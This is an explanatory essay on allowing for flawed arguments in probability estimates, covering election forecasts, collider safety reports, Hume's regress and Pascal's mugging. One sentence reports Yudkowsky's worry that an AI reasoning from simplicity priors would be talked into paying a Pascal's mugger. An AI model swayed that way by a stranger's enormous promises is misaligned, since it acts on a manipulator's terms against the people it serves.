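# Confidence inside and outside an argument: allowing for flawed reasoning in probability estimates

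## The distinction and the argument for it

The internal probability of an event is the figure that an argument or model yields if it is sound. The external probability is the figure a person should hold after allowing for the chance that the argument or model is flawed. The two are usually close, but they diverge when the internal probability is extreme, because a chance of one in a billion is far smaller than the chance that whoever calculated it made a mistake. The difference matters for safety cases such as that of the Large Hadron Collider, for estimates of the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, and for Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises so vast a reward that even a minute chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify paying.

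The best-known statement of the distinction is a LessWrong post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander (2010) imagined that the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight builds a model of an important election from polls and demographics. The model gives the incumbent a greater than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and the reader knows nothing else about the race. Alexander's own confidence in the incumbent would be "significantly less" than the model's figure. Political scientists sometimes build models so confused that the results have no bearing on reality, programmers write bugs that ruin a calculation, and a staff member can swap the candidates' figures when posting the results. Each of these errors happens more often than once in a billion times. Almost all of the probability that the incumbent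 loses therefore comes from the possibility that the model is broken, rather than from the one-in-a-billion upset that the model allows for. The reader can reason this way without having found an error in the model, because the general rate of such errors is high enough to justify the lower confidence.

### The formula

Alexander's post contains no equation. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had published one two years earlier, and a commenter under the post pointed to their paper. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with scientific reports that put tiny probabilities on catastrophes. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

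P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not-A) P(not-A)

- P(X) is the external probability.
- P(X|A) is the internal probability.
- P(not-A) is the chance of a flaw, and P(A), which is one minus that, is the reader's trust in the argument.
- P(X|not-A) is the fallback probability: how likely the event is if the argument is unsound.

The equation follows from the axioms of probability, so any dispute is about which numbers to put in. A report can supply only P(X|A). Its writers can guard against the failure of one step by adding a second, independent route to the same conclusion. But as Ord and colleagues observed, no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed, so a further argument about the first is needed.

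Suppose the reader is 99% confident that the election model is sound, and would give the incumbent a 50% chance of winning without it. The first term is 0.999999999 × 0.99, or just under 0.99, and the second is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The external probability is their sum, about 0.995. The incumbent's chance of losing rises from one in a billion to about one in two hundred, and only about one part in five million of that chance comes from the case where the model is sound and the incumbent still loses.

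A little rearranging gives the size of the correction:

P(X|A) − P(X) = P(not-A) × [P(X|A) − P(X|not-A)]

The reduction equals the chance of a flaw times the distance between the internal probability and the fallback, so it grows as trust in the model shrinks. At 99% trust the estimate falls by half a percentage point, at 90% by five points, and at 50% by twenty-five, to 75%. Alexander wrote that his confidence should drop by an amount "proportional to my trust in the model", which is backwards. He probably meant the distance the model can move a reader's estimate away from the fallback, which does grow in proportion to trust.

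The fallback probability, which applies if the argument is flawed, matters as much as the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues took a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They supposed that the report had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it was, the catastrophe had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The external probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. With a fallback of one half instead, it would be one in two thousand. The same sort of doubt barely changes moderate internal probabilities; in their example, 10% becomes 10.001%.

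### Whether the errors cancel

One might reply that a flawed model can err in either direction. For example, the incumbent's true chance might be 999,999,999,999 in a trillion, and a bug might have kept the program from returning that figure. If upward and downward errors balance, the reader could keep the model's estimate.

Alexander answered by appealing to the prior, the probability a person holds before considering the argument. With two candidates and no information, the prior is 50%, and only strong evidence can justify moving from there to near-certainty. A flaw in that evidence weakens it and moves the estimate back toward 50%. He tested this reasoning by imagining that the figure of 999,999,999 in a billion came from an insane person who hallucinated an angel announcing it. Nobody would accept the figure on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

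Ord and colleagues had answered the same objection more briefly. They conceded it for arbitrary probabilities, but argued that practically any other value is higher when the internal probability is extremely low, and lower when it is extremely high. A commenter under Alexander's post illustrated this with a model that gives a probability of 999,999,999 in a billion, which could be far too high but at most a billionth too low. Another commenter objected that this limit disappears in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because that scale is infinite in both directions.

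That is true of the scale, but the formula averages probabilities, not log odds. Suppose the model puts the chance of a loss at one in a billion, and a flaw is equally likely to have made that figure a thousand times too small or too large. The real chance is then either one in a million or one in a trillion, and the average of those is about one in two million, or five hundred times the model's figure. So allowing for errors that are balanced in log odds still moves an extreme estimate toward the middle.

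The prior is a good first guess at the fallback, P(X|not-A), though some flawed arguments still provide information about X. If the program's output is noise, the reader returns to the prior of 50%. If a staff member swapped the candidates' names, the model's output is excellent evidence that the incumbent will lose, so the fallback for that flaw is close to zero. P(X|not-A) averages over all the ways the argument can go wrong.

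The correction does not always move the estimate toward 50%. Alexander's second case is a lottery with a billion players, one of whom is Bob, so the usual account of lotteries gives him a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. That account could be badly wrong, for instance because someone has fixed the draw, but there is no more reason to think it was fixed for Bob than for anyone else. The fallback is therefore also one in a billion, the bracket in the second equation is zero, and the estimate stays the same however likely the account is to be flawed. A reader who mechanically used one half as the fallback, with a 1% chance of a flaw, would give Bob about a 0.5% chance of winning. The same reasoning would apply to every player, which would imply five million expected winners in a lottery with one prize.

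Some flaws do raise Bob's chance of winning. Alexander mentioned a commissioner who declares everyone a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, it probably accounts for most of Bob's chance. A commenter added that "billion" might be a mishearing of "million". Both possibilities raise every player's chance at once, so the symmetry between players that supports the original figure does not cancel their effect.

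The correction can also raise an estimate. Alexander noted that incumbents in Congress win around 90% of the time. Suppose an unreliable model gives an incumbent a 60% chance of winning, and the reader is 70% confident in the model. If the reader uses 90% as the fallback, the external probability is (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.9), or 69%.

Another commenter worried that casual readers would use the post to justify treating any very improbable hypothesis, such as the existence of God, as only moderately improbable. The formula doesn't justify this, because a hypothesis that was very improbable before anyone argued against it remains very improbable if the argument fails. It is hard, however, to agree on how improbable the hypothesis was to begin with. Alexander himself accepted confidence levels of one in 10^20 for very complex situations and for questions with many mutually exclusive answers.

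### Sound arithmetic, wrong question

Alexander's real example of someone confusing the two probabilities is a calculation from an online discussion of creationism, apparently derived from one by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. It rests on the assumption that all the parts of a cell, some 60,000 proteins in roughly 100 different combinations, must come together before life can start. The calculated odds against this happening by chance are 10^4,478,296 to one, and the argument's conclusion is that a creator is probable by the same margin.

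Alexander granted that the calculation probably does give that number. But the number is the chance that a whole cell would assemble at random in the way the calculation represents, and the question was whether life could arise without God. Evolutionary biology does not propose that modern cells assembled in a single random draw. One commenter laid out the argument in steps: cells exist; without a designer, only blind chance could have produced them; a designer might well have produced them; so the existence of cells is overwhelming evidence for a designer. The inference is valid, but the exponent depends on the second premise, which is false.

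Even a convinced creationist should have arrived at a far smaller number. Let X be the statement that life arose without a creator. Suppose the creationist allows a one-in-a-million chance that the premise about blind chance is wrong, and gives X even odds if it is. P(X) is then at least one in two million, so the odds in favour of a creator cannot exceed about two million to one, however large the exponent in the calculation.

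Alexander's own comparison used Ganser's syndrome, a rare psychiatric condition that he described as a compulsion to say false things. He supposed that it affects one person in a hundred million, so the chance that a hundred thousand biologists all have it independently is one in 10^800,000. That is larger than the creationist's figure of one in 10^4,478,296 by millions of orders of magnitude. Someone who took that figure at face value ought to find it more believable that the biologists all have Ganser's syndrome than that evolution is true.

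A proved theorem is the limiting case, where the internal probability is 1. A valid proof guarantees the theorem, so the only remaining doubt is whether the proof contains a mistake. The chance that the theorem is false is the chance that the proof is flawed times the chance that the theorem is false given a flawed proof. If a reader gives the proof a 1% chance of being flawed, and thinks the theorem is four times as likely to be true as false even with a flawed proof, the remaining doubt is 0.2%. Mathematicians have overturned enough accepted proofs for this doubt to matter. The opposite case is a scientific report that calls a disaster impossible. As Ord and colleagues pointed out, such a report establishes that P(X|A) = 0, which is consistent with P(X) being greater than zero.

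### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters use the similar terms "inside view" and "outside view" for a different distinction, and at least one commenter on Alexander's post confused the two pairs. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to popularize the forecasters' terms. The inside view is an estimate based on the details of the case at hand, and the outside view is one based on the record of similar cases. Someone planning a new kitchen takes the inside view by adding up the weeks each job should need, and the outside view by asking how long other people's kitchens took.

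Either the inside view or the outside view can serve as the argument A. If eight out of ten comparable kitchens ran late, the outside view gives an 80% chance of running late, but that is still an internal probability. The planner may have miscounted or picked kitchens that are not comparable. A natural way to estimate the chance of such a flaw is to take the outside view again and ask how often arguments of that kind have failed before.

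### The 2016 US election forecasts

Six years after Alexander's post, forecasts of the US presidential election provided a milder version of his example. On election day, HuffPost's *It's Finally Election Day, And Things Look Good For Democrats* (2016) put Hillary Clinton's chance at 98.2% and gave Donald Trump "essentially no path" to victory. The New York Times (2016) had Clinton at 85%. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump 29%, according to BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016), a comparison made after he won.

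The models differed much less in their polling estimates than in the probability they gave. On election day Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) compared FiveThirtyEight with the Princeton Election Consortium, where Sam Wang's model had Clinton above 99%. Both had her about three points ahead nationally, with projected totals of 302 and 307 electoral votes, and she needed 270 to win. The article observed that a figure like Wang's depends on every assumption in the model being true, and that the alternatives deserve some weight too. Votamatic (2016), a polling-analysis site, similarly attributed FiveThirtyEight's lower figure to its forecasters' lower trust in the polls, rather than to a reading of the data as better for Trump. That lower trust widened the range of possible results and pulled Clinton's chance back toward 50%.

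Wang had been open about how much his estimate depended on a single assumption. Two days before the vote, Wang (2016) explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* that all the polls would have to move 2.6 points together to produce a tie. To turn that lead into a probability, he needed the likely size of an error shared by all the polls, which he had set below one point. At 1.1 points, Clinton's chance became 95%. Only an error of five points lowered it to FiveThirtyEight's level, and he could find no precedent for an error that large. On the morning of the election, with the lead at 2.2 points, Wang's *Final Projections 2016* (2016) gave her a 93% chance under the revised assumption. The next day, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five.

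Before the 2020 election, he said on the Princeton Election Consortium site that assuming an error of two points would have given Clinton a 68% chance of winning in 2016. That figure also seems to contain a mistake. It uses a lead of 1.1 points, but his election-day page lists 2.2, which gives roughly 82% by his method.

The other confident forecasters described much the same failure. In the HuffPost post-mortem, the forecaster maintained that the statistics were sound but the data were wrong: "I assumed they would be right." In *Election forecasting updating error*, Gelman (2016) found that he and a colleague had ignored the correlation between pieces of early-voting data. Polls and early-voting tallies pointed to the same winner, which produced what he called a "false feeling of near-certainty".

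One election is weak evidence about which model was best. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about seventeen times the probability of winning that HuffPost did, which is some evidence in FiveThirtyEight's favor. BuzzFeed News also scored the state-by-state probabilities, and FiveThirtyEight scored best, although Wang called more states correctly than any other forecaster in the comparison. But the forecasts mostly missed in the same direction across states, so the states are not fifty separate tests. Before the result, Quanta Magazine had seen no evidence for as much uncertainty as FiveThirtyEight assumed.

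FiveThirtyEight's 71% for Clinton was also an internal probability. Its forecasters had included shared polling error in the model, but not the possibility of a bug in their own code. A reader who knew only HuffPost's 98.2%, gave its model a 90% chance of being sound, and assumed even odds if it was flawed would have arrived at about 93%. To reach 71% that way, the reader would have had to put the chance of a flaw above one half.

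## How large the correction should be

When an argument gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, the external probability depends almost entirely on the chance that the argument is flawed and on the fallback, which is the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed. In the example from Ord and colleagues, a report gives a probability of one in a billion, and the chance of a flaw and the fallback are both one in a thousand. The total is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. The total would still be about one in a million if the report's figure were one in a trillion, but halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve it.

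A moderate internal probability changes little when flaws are rare, but substantially when they are common. With a 40% chance of a flaw and a fallback probability of 50%, an internal probability of 10% becomes 26%.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually ask whether they have the right model and the right values for its parameters. Ord and colleagues thought this too crude, because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and errors in the theory behind the model. They split the soundness of an argument into three conditions:

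P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

- T: the background theory is adequate.
- M: the model derived from the theory is adequate.
- C: the calculations are correct.

"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the question. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for an asteroid's path but not for an electron's orbital. If a reader gives the theory a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculations 99% each, the whole argument has about a 97.9% chance of being sound. The 2.1% chance of a flaw is almost exactly the sum of the chances of a flaw in each part, so improving the theory, the strongest part, would lower it by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

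Lord Kelvin, a Victorian physicist, used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was wrong because his theory left out radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside and which nobody yet knew about.

In Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, the error was in the model. The designers at Los Alamos understood the relevant physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the explosion's energy. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers knew the stakes were high, so the case is a worrying sign that care alone may not prevent such errors.

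The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because of a mistake in calculation. A piece of Lockheed Martin's control software used Imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones. A second team that repeated the calculation would probably have caught this, but other Victorian physicists checking Kelvin's work would have repeated his mistake.

### How often arguments fail

One crude measure is the share of papers that journals retract. Ord and colleagues cited a 2007 analysis that found 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Using a statistical model, the analysis estimated that the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do. Even that is a lower bound on the rate of serious error, because a journal retracts a paper only after someone notices the flaw and the journal agrees that it matters.

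Retractions have since become more common. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) gives a rate of 0.02% to 0.04% for the literature as a whole and around 0.2% for recent years, compared with estimates that from 40% to over 80% of the unretracted literature is unreliable. Some of the rise comes from better detection. According to The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates*, fraud is easier to find now that more papers are online and software can compare their images and text. The counts also depend on when publishers carry out mass retractions, so a fall in retractions doesn't necessarily mean that research has become more reliable. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* counted 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than the year before, and suggested that several mass retractions in 2024 could explain the drop.

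infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, and fabricated citations had increased twelvefold in two years. A paper with a fabricated reference may still reach the right conclusion, but neither its authors nor its reviewers checked that reference.

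Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they used data from hospitals, where people have strong reasons to get the numbers right. Staff gave the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of cases. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but are unlikely to be many orders of magnitude better, so Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand as a reasonable chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. Audits of spreadsheets in real-world use have found error rates of around 88%. Software errors can also stay hidden for a long time. For nine years, a search routine in Java's standard libraries had a bug that appeared only with very large lists.

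Checking reduces these rates, but slowly. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* (2008) cited research in which a round of checking typically found about 80% of the errors. At that rate, a 1% chance of error falls to 0.2% after one check and 0.04% after two. Getting below one in a million would take six checks, assuming each caught 80% of the remaining errors.

These figures measure different things, and most of the errors counted would not overturn a conclusion. The figures are compatible with an ordinary paper having a chance of a flaw between about one in a thousand and nearly one half. In the one-in-a-billion example, that range gives an external probability between one in a million and about one in two thousand. A safety report by several teams should be less likely to contain a flaw than an ordinary paper, but this evidence gives no reason to think the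 chance is near one in a billion.

### The colliders

Particle accelerators were the standard test case. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The usual reply was that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years, many of them at higher energies, and the Earth and the stars are still here. In the online discussions that prompted *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, one commenter concluded from this that the chance of disaster was one in 10^25.

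Alexander thought it presumptuous to give such a simple argument more than a 99% chance of being flawless. If the fallback equals the prior, an argument trusted at 99% can lower the probability of disaster by at most a factor of a hundred, because the flawed case contributes 1% of the prior however small the internal probability is. Someone who started at one in a million could therefore go no lower than one in a hundred million.

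The argument did have a gap. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, physicists who investigated the risk for CERN, pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so some of its black holes could be slow enough to stay inside it. A commenter under *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* explained that the gap matters only if such black holes fail to evaporate and lose their electric charge.

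Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York would produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into strange matter. A 1999 analysis that formed a key part of RHIC's safety report put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

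RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this using data on when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

Adding independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt. Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons for thinking the LHC safe. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay almost at once. If they don't decay, they should be unable to shed their charge, which closes the gap in the cosmic-ray argument. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

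If each of these arguments had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail only one time in a million. But they share authors and some physics. If the failure of the first gave each of the others a 50% chance of failing, all three would fail about one time in 400.

Ord and colleagues admired this structure but did not think it settled the matter. They supposed that society would accept a thousand expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume that without a substantive argument.

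A commenter under Alexander's post gave a good reason for a low fallback probability of disaster, though not a number. The prediction that the LHC could make black holes at all comes from speculative physics such as string theory, which also predicts that they evaporate. If that physics is wrong, most likely no black holes form. A disaster would require a theory that is right about their formation but wrong about their decay, and that nobody has yet noticed. The history of the safety argument also supports a low fallback. Physicists found two real gaps in the argument, and after each repair the conclusion was still that the collider was safe.

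### Whether doubt needs a reason

All these corrections rely on general error rates, not on any fault the reader has found. Earlier in the same year as Alexander's post, the LessWrong user komponisto (2010) argued in *Advancing Certainty* that people who worry about overconfidence had begun to overcorrect.

The target was a test proposed by Yudkowsky, who asked whether he could make a million statements with as much authority as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He thought he could not, which suggests that his probability of disaster should be higher than one in a million. De Blanc (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, quoted a smaller version of the test. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could be 99.99% confident of statements like "53 is a prime number", since anyone who made 10,000 independent statements of that sort would get more than one wrong.

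In komponisto's view, the image of a million statements is misleading because it brings to mind an exhausted person who will eventually slip up, whereas a probability measures the strength of the evidence. Komponisto preferred to imagine a computer applying a person's model of the world to thousands of cases in a few seconds. An estimate of the chance that the model is wrong is itself a belief, and needs reasons as good as those for any other. Scientists can also find out why Kelvin went wrong and avoid repeating his mistake, which makes his failure weaker evidence against their own predictions. Komponisto considered taking baseless hypotheses seriously a greater danger than overconfidence.

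The two argued about this in the comments under Alexander's post. Alexander replied that a physicist who has learned from Kelvin belongs in the class of past scientists who also studied their predecessors' mistakes and planned to avoid them. That class has a success rate below 100% and may well include Kelvin. He suggested checking whether the best physicists of 1950 made more successful predictions over the next fifty years than those of 1850 had. If they didn't, there would be little reason to expect today's physicists to do better. He also mentioned a test on which he got two of the ten answers he had given 96% confidence wrong. A perfectly calibrated person would do at least that badly only about 6% of the time.

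Komponisto's interest in the dispute came partly from a murder case. Komponisto had put the probability that Amanda Knox, an American student convicted of murder in Italy, was guilty at 0.001, but had backed down after others complained that the estimate was too confident. Knox's final acquittal in 2015 doesn't settle who was right, because it fits an estimate of 0.1 almost as well.

One exchange under *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* supports Yudkowsky's side. A commenter was "entirely prepared" to make a million statements as confident as the one about the LHC, citing the cosmic-ray argument. When another commenter described the gap that Giddings and Mangano had found, the first admitted not knowing how a black hole could lose its charge. The conclusion survived, but the argument meant to justify such extreme confidence had a gap. Knowing about Kelvin had not helped, because debugging removes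 only the errors that someone has found.

Comments on *Advancing Certainty* raised a weakness in the million-statements test. Few people could make a million varied predictions without a mistake, yet it is reasonable to be far more than 99.9999% sure that a particular lottery ticket will lose. One commenter resolved this using Ord and colleagues' formula, in which the fallback is also tiny, as in Alexander's lottery example. The test gives the average failure rate for a class of statements, but some of those statements have much lower fallbacks than others.

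A fixed minimum probability also leads to contradictions. In the comments on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, one person suggested giving a probability of about one in a thousand to the fear, held by a small minority of scientists, that the LHC would destroy the Earth. Another pointed out that the same reasoning could apply to more than a thousand mutually exclusive theories of disaster, and their probabilities would then total more than one. The reply was that one in a thousand was only a starting guess.

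Most of this disagreement disappears if we consider the chance of a flaw separately from the fallback. Alexander is more persuasive about the chance of a flaw, because past errors are a reason for doubt even when nobody can identify the next one. The warning in *Advancing Certainty* applies to the fallback, which stays low for a hypothesis that was improbable to begin with.

### Doubting the doubt

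If every estimate needs a correction, the corrected estimate seems to need one too. A commenter under Alexander's post imagined being 90% certain that an object is a "blegg", a made-up category, and then learning that the method behind that estimate fails one time in ten. Multiplying 90% by 90% gives 81%. But that figure also came from a fallible method, so the commenter multiplied again to get 72.9%, and nothing seems to stop the estimate from shrinking toward zero.

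Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives only the probability that the method works and the object is a blegg, which is 81%. It leaves out the fallback, the probability that the object is a blegg if the method has failed. Multiplying the 10% chance that the object is not a blegg by 0.9 gives 9%, so the two probabilities add up to 90% instead of 100%. With a fallback of 50%, the corrected figure is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.5), or 86%.

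Later corrections depend on what each new doubt is about. If each round adds a new 10% chance that the whole estimate is worthless, the estimate falls from 90% to 86%, 82.4%, 79.2% and so on, approaching the 50% fallback but never going below it. This would suit an argument in which someone keeps finding separate weak steps.

A doubt about the previous doubt has less effect. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020) worked through a chain of this kind in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*. A statement A is 90% likely if B is true and 50% likely if B is false, B depends on C in the same way, and so on. As the chain gets longer, the probability of A falls from 90% to 86%, then to 84.4%, and approaches five sixths, about 83.3%. Each correction is 40% as large as the one before. With other numbers the probability can rise. If the conditional probabilities are 80% and 30%, and the last statement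 in the chain has a 50% chance of being true, the probability of A rises from 55% toward 60% as the chain gets longer.

Replies under Alexander's post had reached similar conclusions without the calculation. One commenter called the repeated multiplication double-counting, because someone who has already allowed for the chance that their reasoning is unreliable learns nothing new by restating that doubt and has no reason to update again. The commenter added that even when each doubt is new, successive doubts have exponentially smaller effects on the original probability, so it converges.

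Hume described the regress long before LessWrong did, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He began with mathematics, whose rules are certain although the people applying them make mistakes. He concluded that we must check every judgement against "a kind of history of all the instances" in which our understanding has deceived us, which is close to asking for an error rate. But the check is also a judgement and needs its own check. Hume thought that continuing this forever would leave "nothing of the original probability". Since people still believe things, he inferred that belief rests on custom and feeling more than on reason.

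Later readers, including the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and W. V. Quine, treated Hume's argument as a chain of multiplications. According to Peijnenburg and Atkinson, none of them noticed the missing term. When that term is included, the contribution of each further doubt shrinks to nothing, so the original belief can remain almost certain however long the chain becomes.

Ord and colleagues addressed a short version of the regress by considering that their own paper might be mistaken. They supposed, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their method was wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The probability in their example would then be (0.9 × 10^-9) + (0.1 × 10^-6), or about one in ten million. This is a tenth of the figure their method gives, but still a hundred times the safety report's figure.

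## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Allowing for flawed arguments raises a very small probability estimate, and even a very small probability can decide what a person should do when the stakes are large enough. Pascal's mugging relies on this effect of large stakes, and it is a problem for anyone who chooses by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

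Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers: 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. A fourth arrow makes the number far larger still, but the number takes only a few symbols to write. The usual formal versions of Occam's razor base a hypothesis's prior on the length of the shortest program that describes it, so adding an arrow barely lowers the prior but enormously increases the number of victims. Yudkowsky was sure that he shouldn't pay but could not satisfactorily explain why, and he worried that an AI built to reason from such priors would have no instinct to refuse.

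Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal values every extra day of happy life equally, and his wallet is worth one such day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his promise. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. This makes the expected gain about 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

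### Humility and the lottery ticket

Bostrom's mugger appeals to humility. When Pascal doubts him, he replies "we are all fallible, right?" and remarks that Pascal must be very confident in his ability to tell a liar from an honest man. He seems to have a point, because the case against magical powers is an argument, and hardly any argument deserves trust to one part in 10^20. But if Pascal therefore refuses to give any disputed claim a probability below one in a million, the expected gain from the same offer rises from 100 days to a trillion days.

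In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that this step can lead someone from confusion to great confidence in a surprising conclusion. He considered a donation that might save 10^50 lives. Someone who feels too unsure to assign this a probability below one in a million will calculate that the donation saves 10^44 lives on average, and will conclude that it is overwhelmingly valuable.

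The LessWrong user ciphergoth used a lottery to object to the million-statements test in a discussion under *Advancing Certainty*. By that test, your chance of winning seems to be at least one in a million. The jackpot is far more than a million times the price of a ticket, so by that reasoning you should buy one. Ciphergoth called this "a kind of real-life Pascal's mugging".

The commenter who answered the objection by pointing to the tiny fallback also rewrote the formula for the expected value of a ticket:

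E = p × E(calculated) + (1 − p) × x

Here p is your confidence in the calculation and x is the ticket's value if the calculation is wrong. A mistake in your arithmetic doesn't make you likely to win, so x is still close to the loss of the ticket price. The argument for playing is mistaken because it uses the jackpot as the value of x.

Suppose a one-dollar ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning $50 million. You think there is a 1% chance that you have the odds wrong, and that if you do, the real chance is ten times higher. Your external probability of winning is then about 1.09 in 100 million, and the expected prize rises from 50 cents to about 55. For the ticket to break even, the chance of winning if you have the odds wrong would have to be about one in a million, a hundred times the advertised chance. As with Bob's lottery, few flaws would raise your ticket's chance that much.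 Ord and colleagues borrowed Yudkowsky's related observation that nobody could run a lottery if people could not predict probabilities below one in a million.

The same reply removes Pascal's one-in-a-million minimum. Even if physics is badly wrong and some people do have magical powers, it doesn't follow that this man is one of them, much less that he would use those powers in exchange for a wallet. But in a lottery, the number of tickets and prizes gives a basis for estimating the fallback probability, and the mugger's case has nothing comparable. The mugger can also keep raising his offer, and if the fallback probability stays fixed as he does, the expected gain will eventually exceed the value of the wallet.

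To block this, the probability must fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal reasons this way about money. He gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of returning 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of returning 20,000, because he doubts that the man has so much. Once the talk turns to magic, he stops lowering the probability. Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions of huge numbers suggests that Pascal couldn't lower it enough anyway, at least if his priors depend only on how simple a hypothesis is.

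### Whether the dangers cancel

Readers worried that the method Ord and colleagues proposed would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, so the world is just as likely to end because someone did *not* drop it. The expected losses cancel out, so the choice can be based on ordinary considerations.

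Commenters on Yudkowsky's post made the same reply to the mugger, saying that he might kill the people even if you pay, or spare them even if you don't. Someone answered that people keep their word more often than chance, so the threat is at least weak evidence about what he will do. A third commenter thought this generalization didn't apply to the mugger. If he really comes from outside the Matrix, he isn't an ordinary person, and if he doesn't, he has already told an outrageous lie for profit. The answer was that the link between words and actions might be weaker for such a being, but would still be above zero.

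With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the pencil reply can still work if the two dangers are slightly unequal. If dropping the pencil were more dangerous than holding it by one part in 10^20, the difference would be less than a ten-billionth of a death. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the two dangers would have to match almost perfectly. Yudkowsky had foreseen this and expected any remaining difference to dominate the calculation.

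### Russell's models

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to decide in advance how to treat future muggers, allowing for mistakes in his estimates. Each mugger will ask Pascal how probable he thinks it is that the offer is genuine, and then promise enough to make paying look worthwhile.

In the simpler of Russell's two models, the evidence supports a probability of honesty of 10^-16 for half of all muggers and 10^-20 for the other half. Pascal can't tell the two types apart, so his estimate is equally likely to be either figure, while the real average is about 5 × 10^-17 whichever he guesses. Suppose the mugger always offers an apparent return of 1.5 for a wallet worth 1. After the higher estimate, he will promise 1.5 × 10^16 days, which are really worth about 0.75, so Pascal should refuse. After the lower estimate,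 he has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are really worth more than 7,500.

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest, because an unusually low estimate is probably too low, and the mugger has based his promise on it. Pascal objects that if he knew his estimates were worthless, he would ignore them and keep his prior. Arnauld agrees, but points out that real estimates contain some information, so Pascal should move part of the way from his prior toward them, and he can be wrong about how far.

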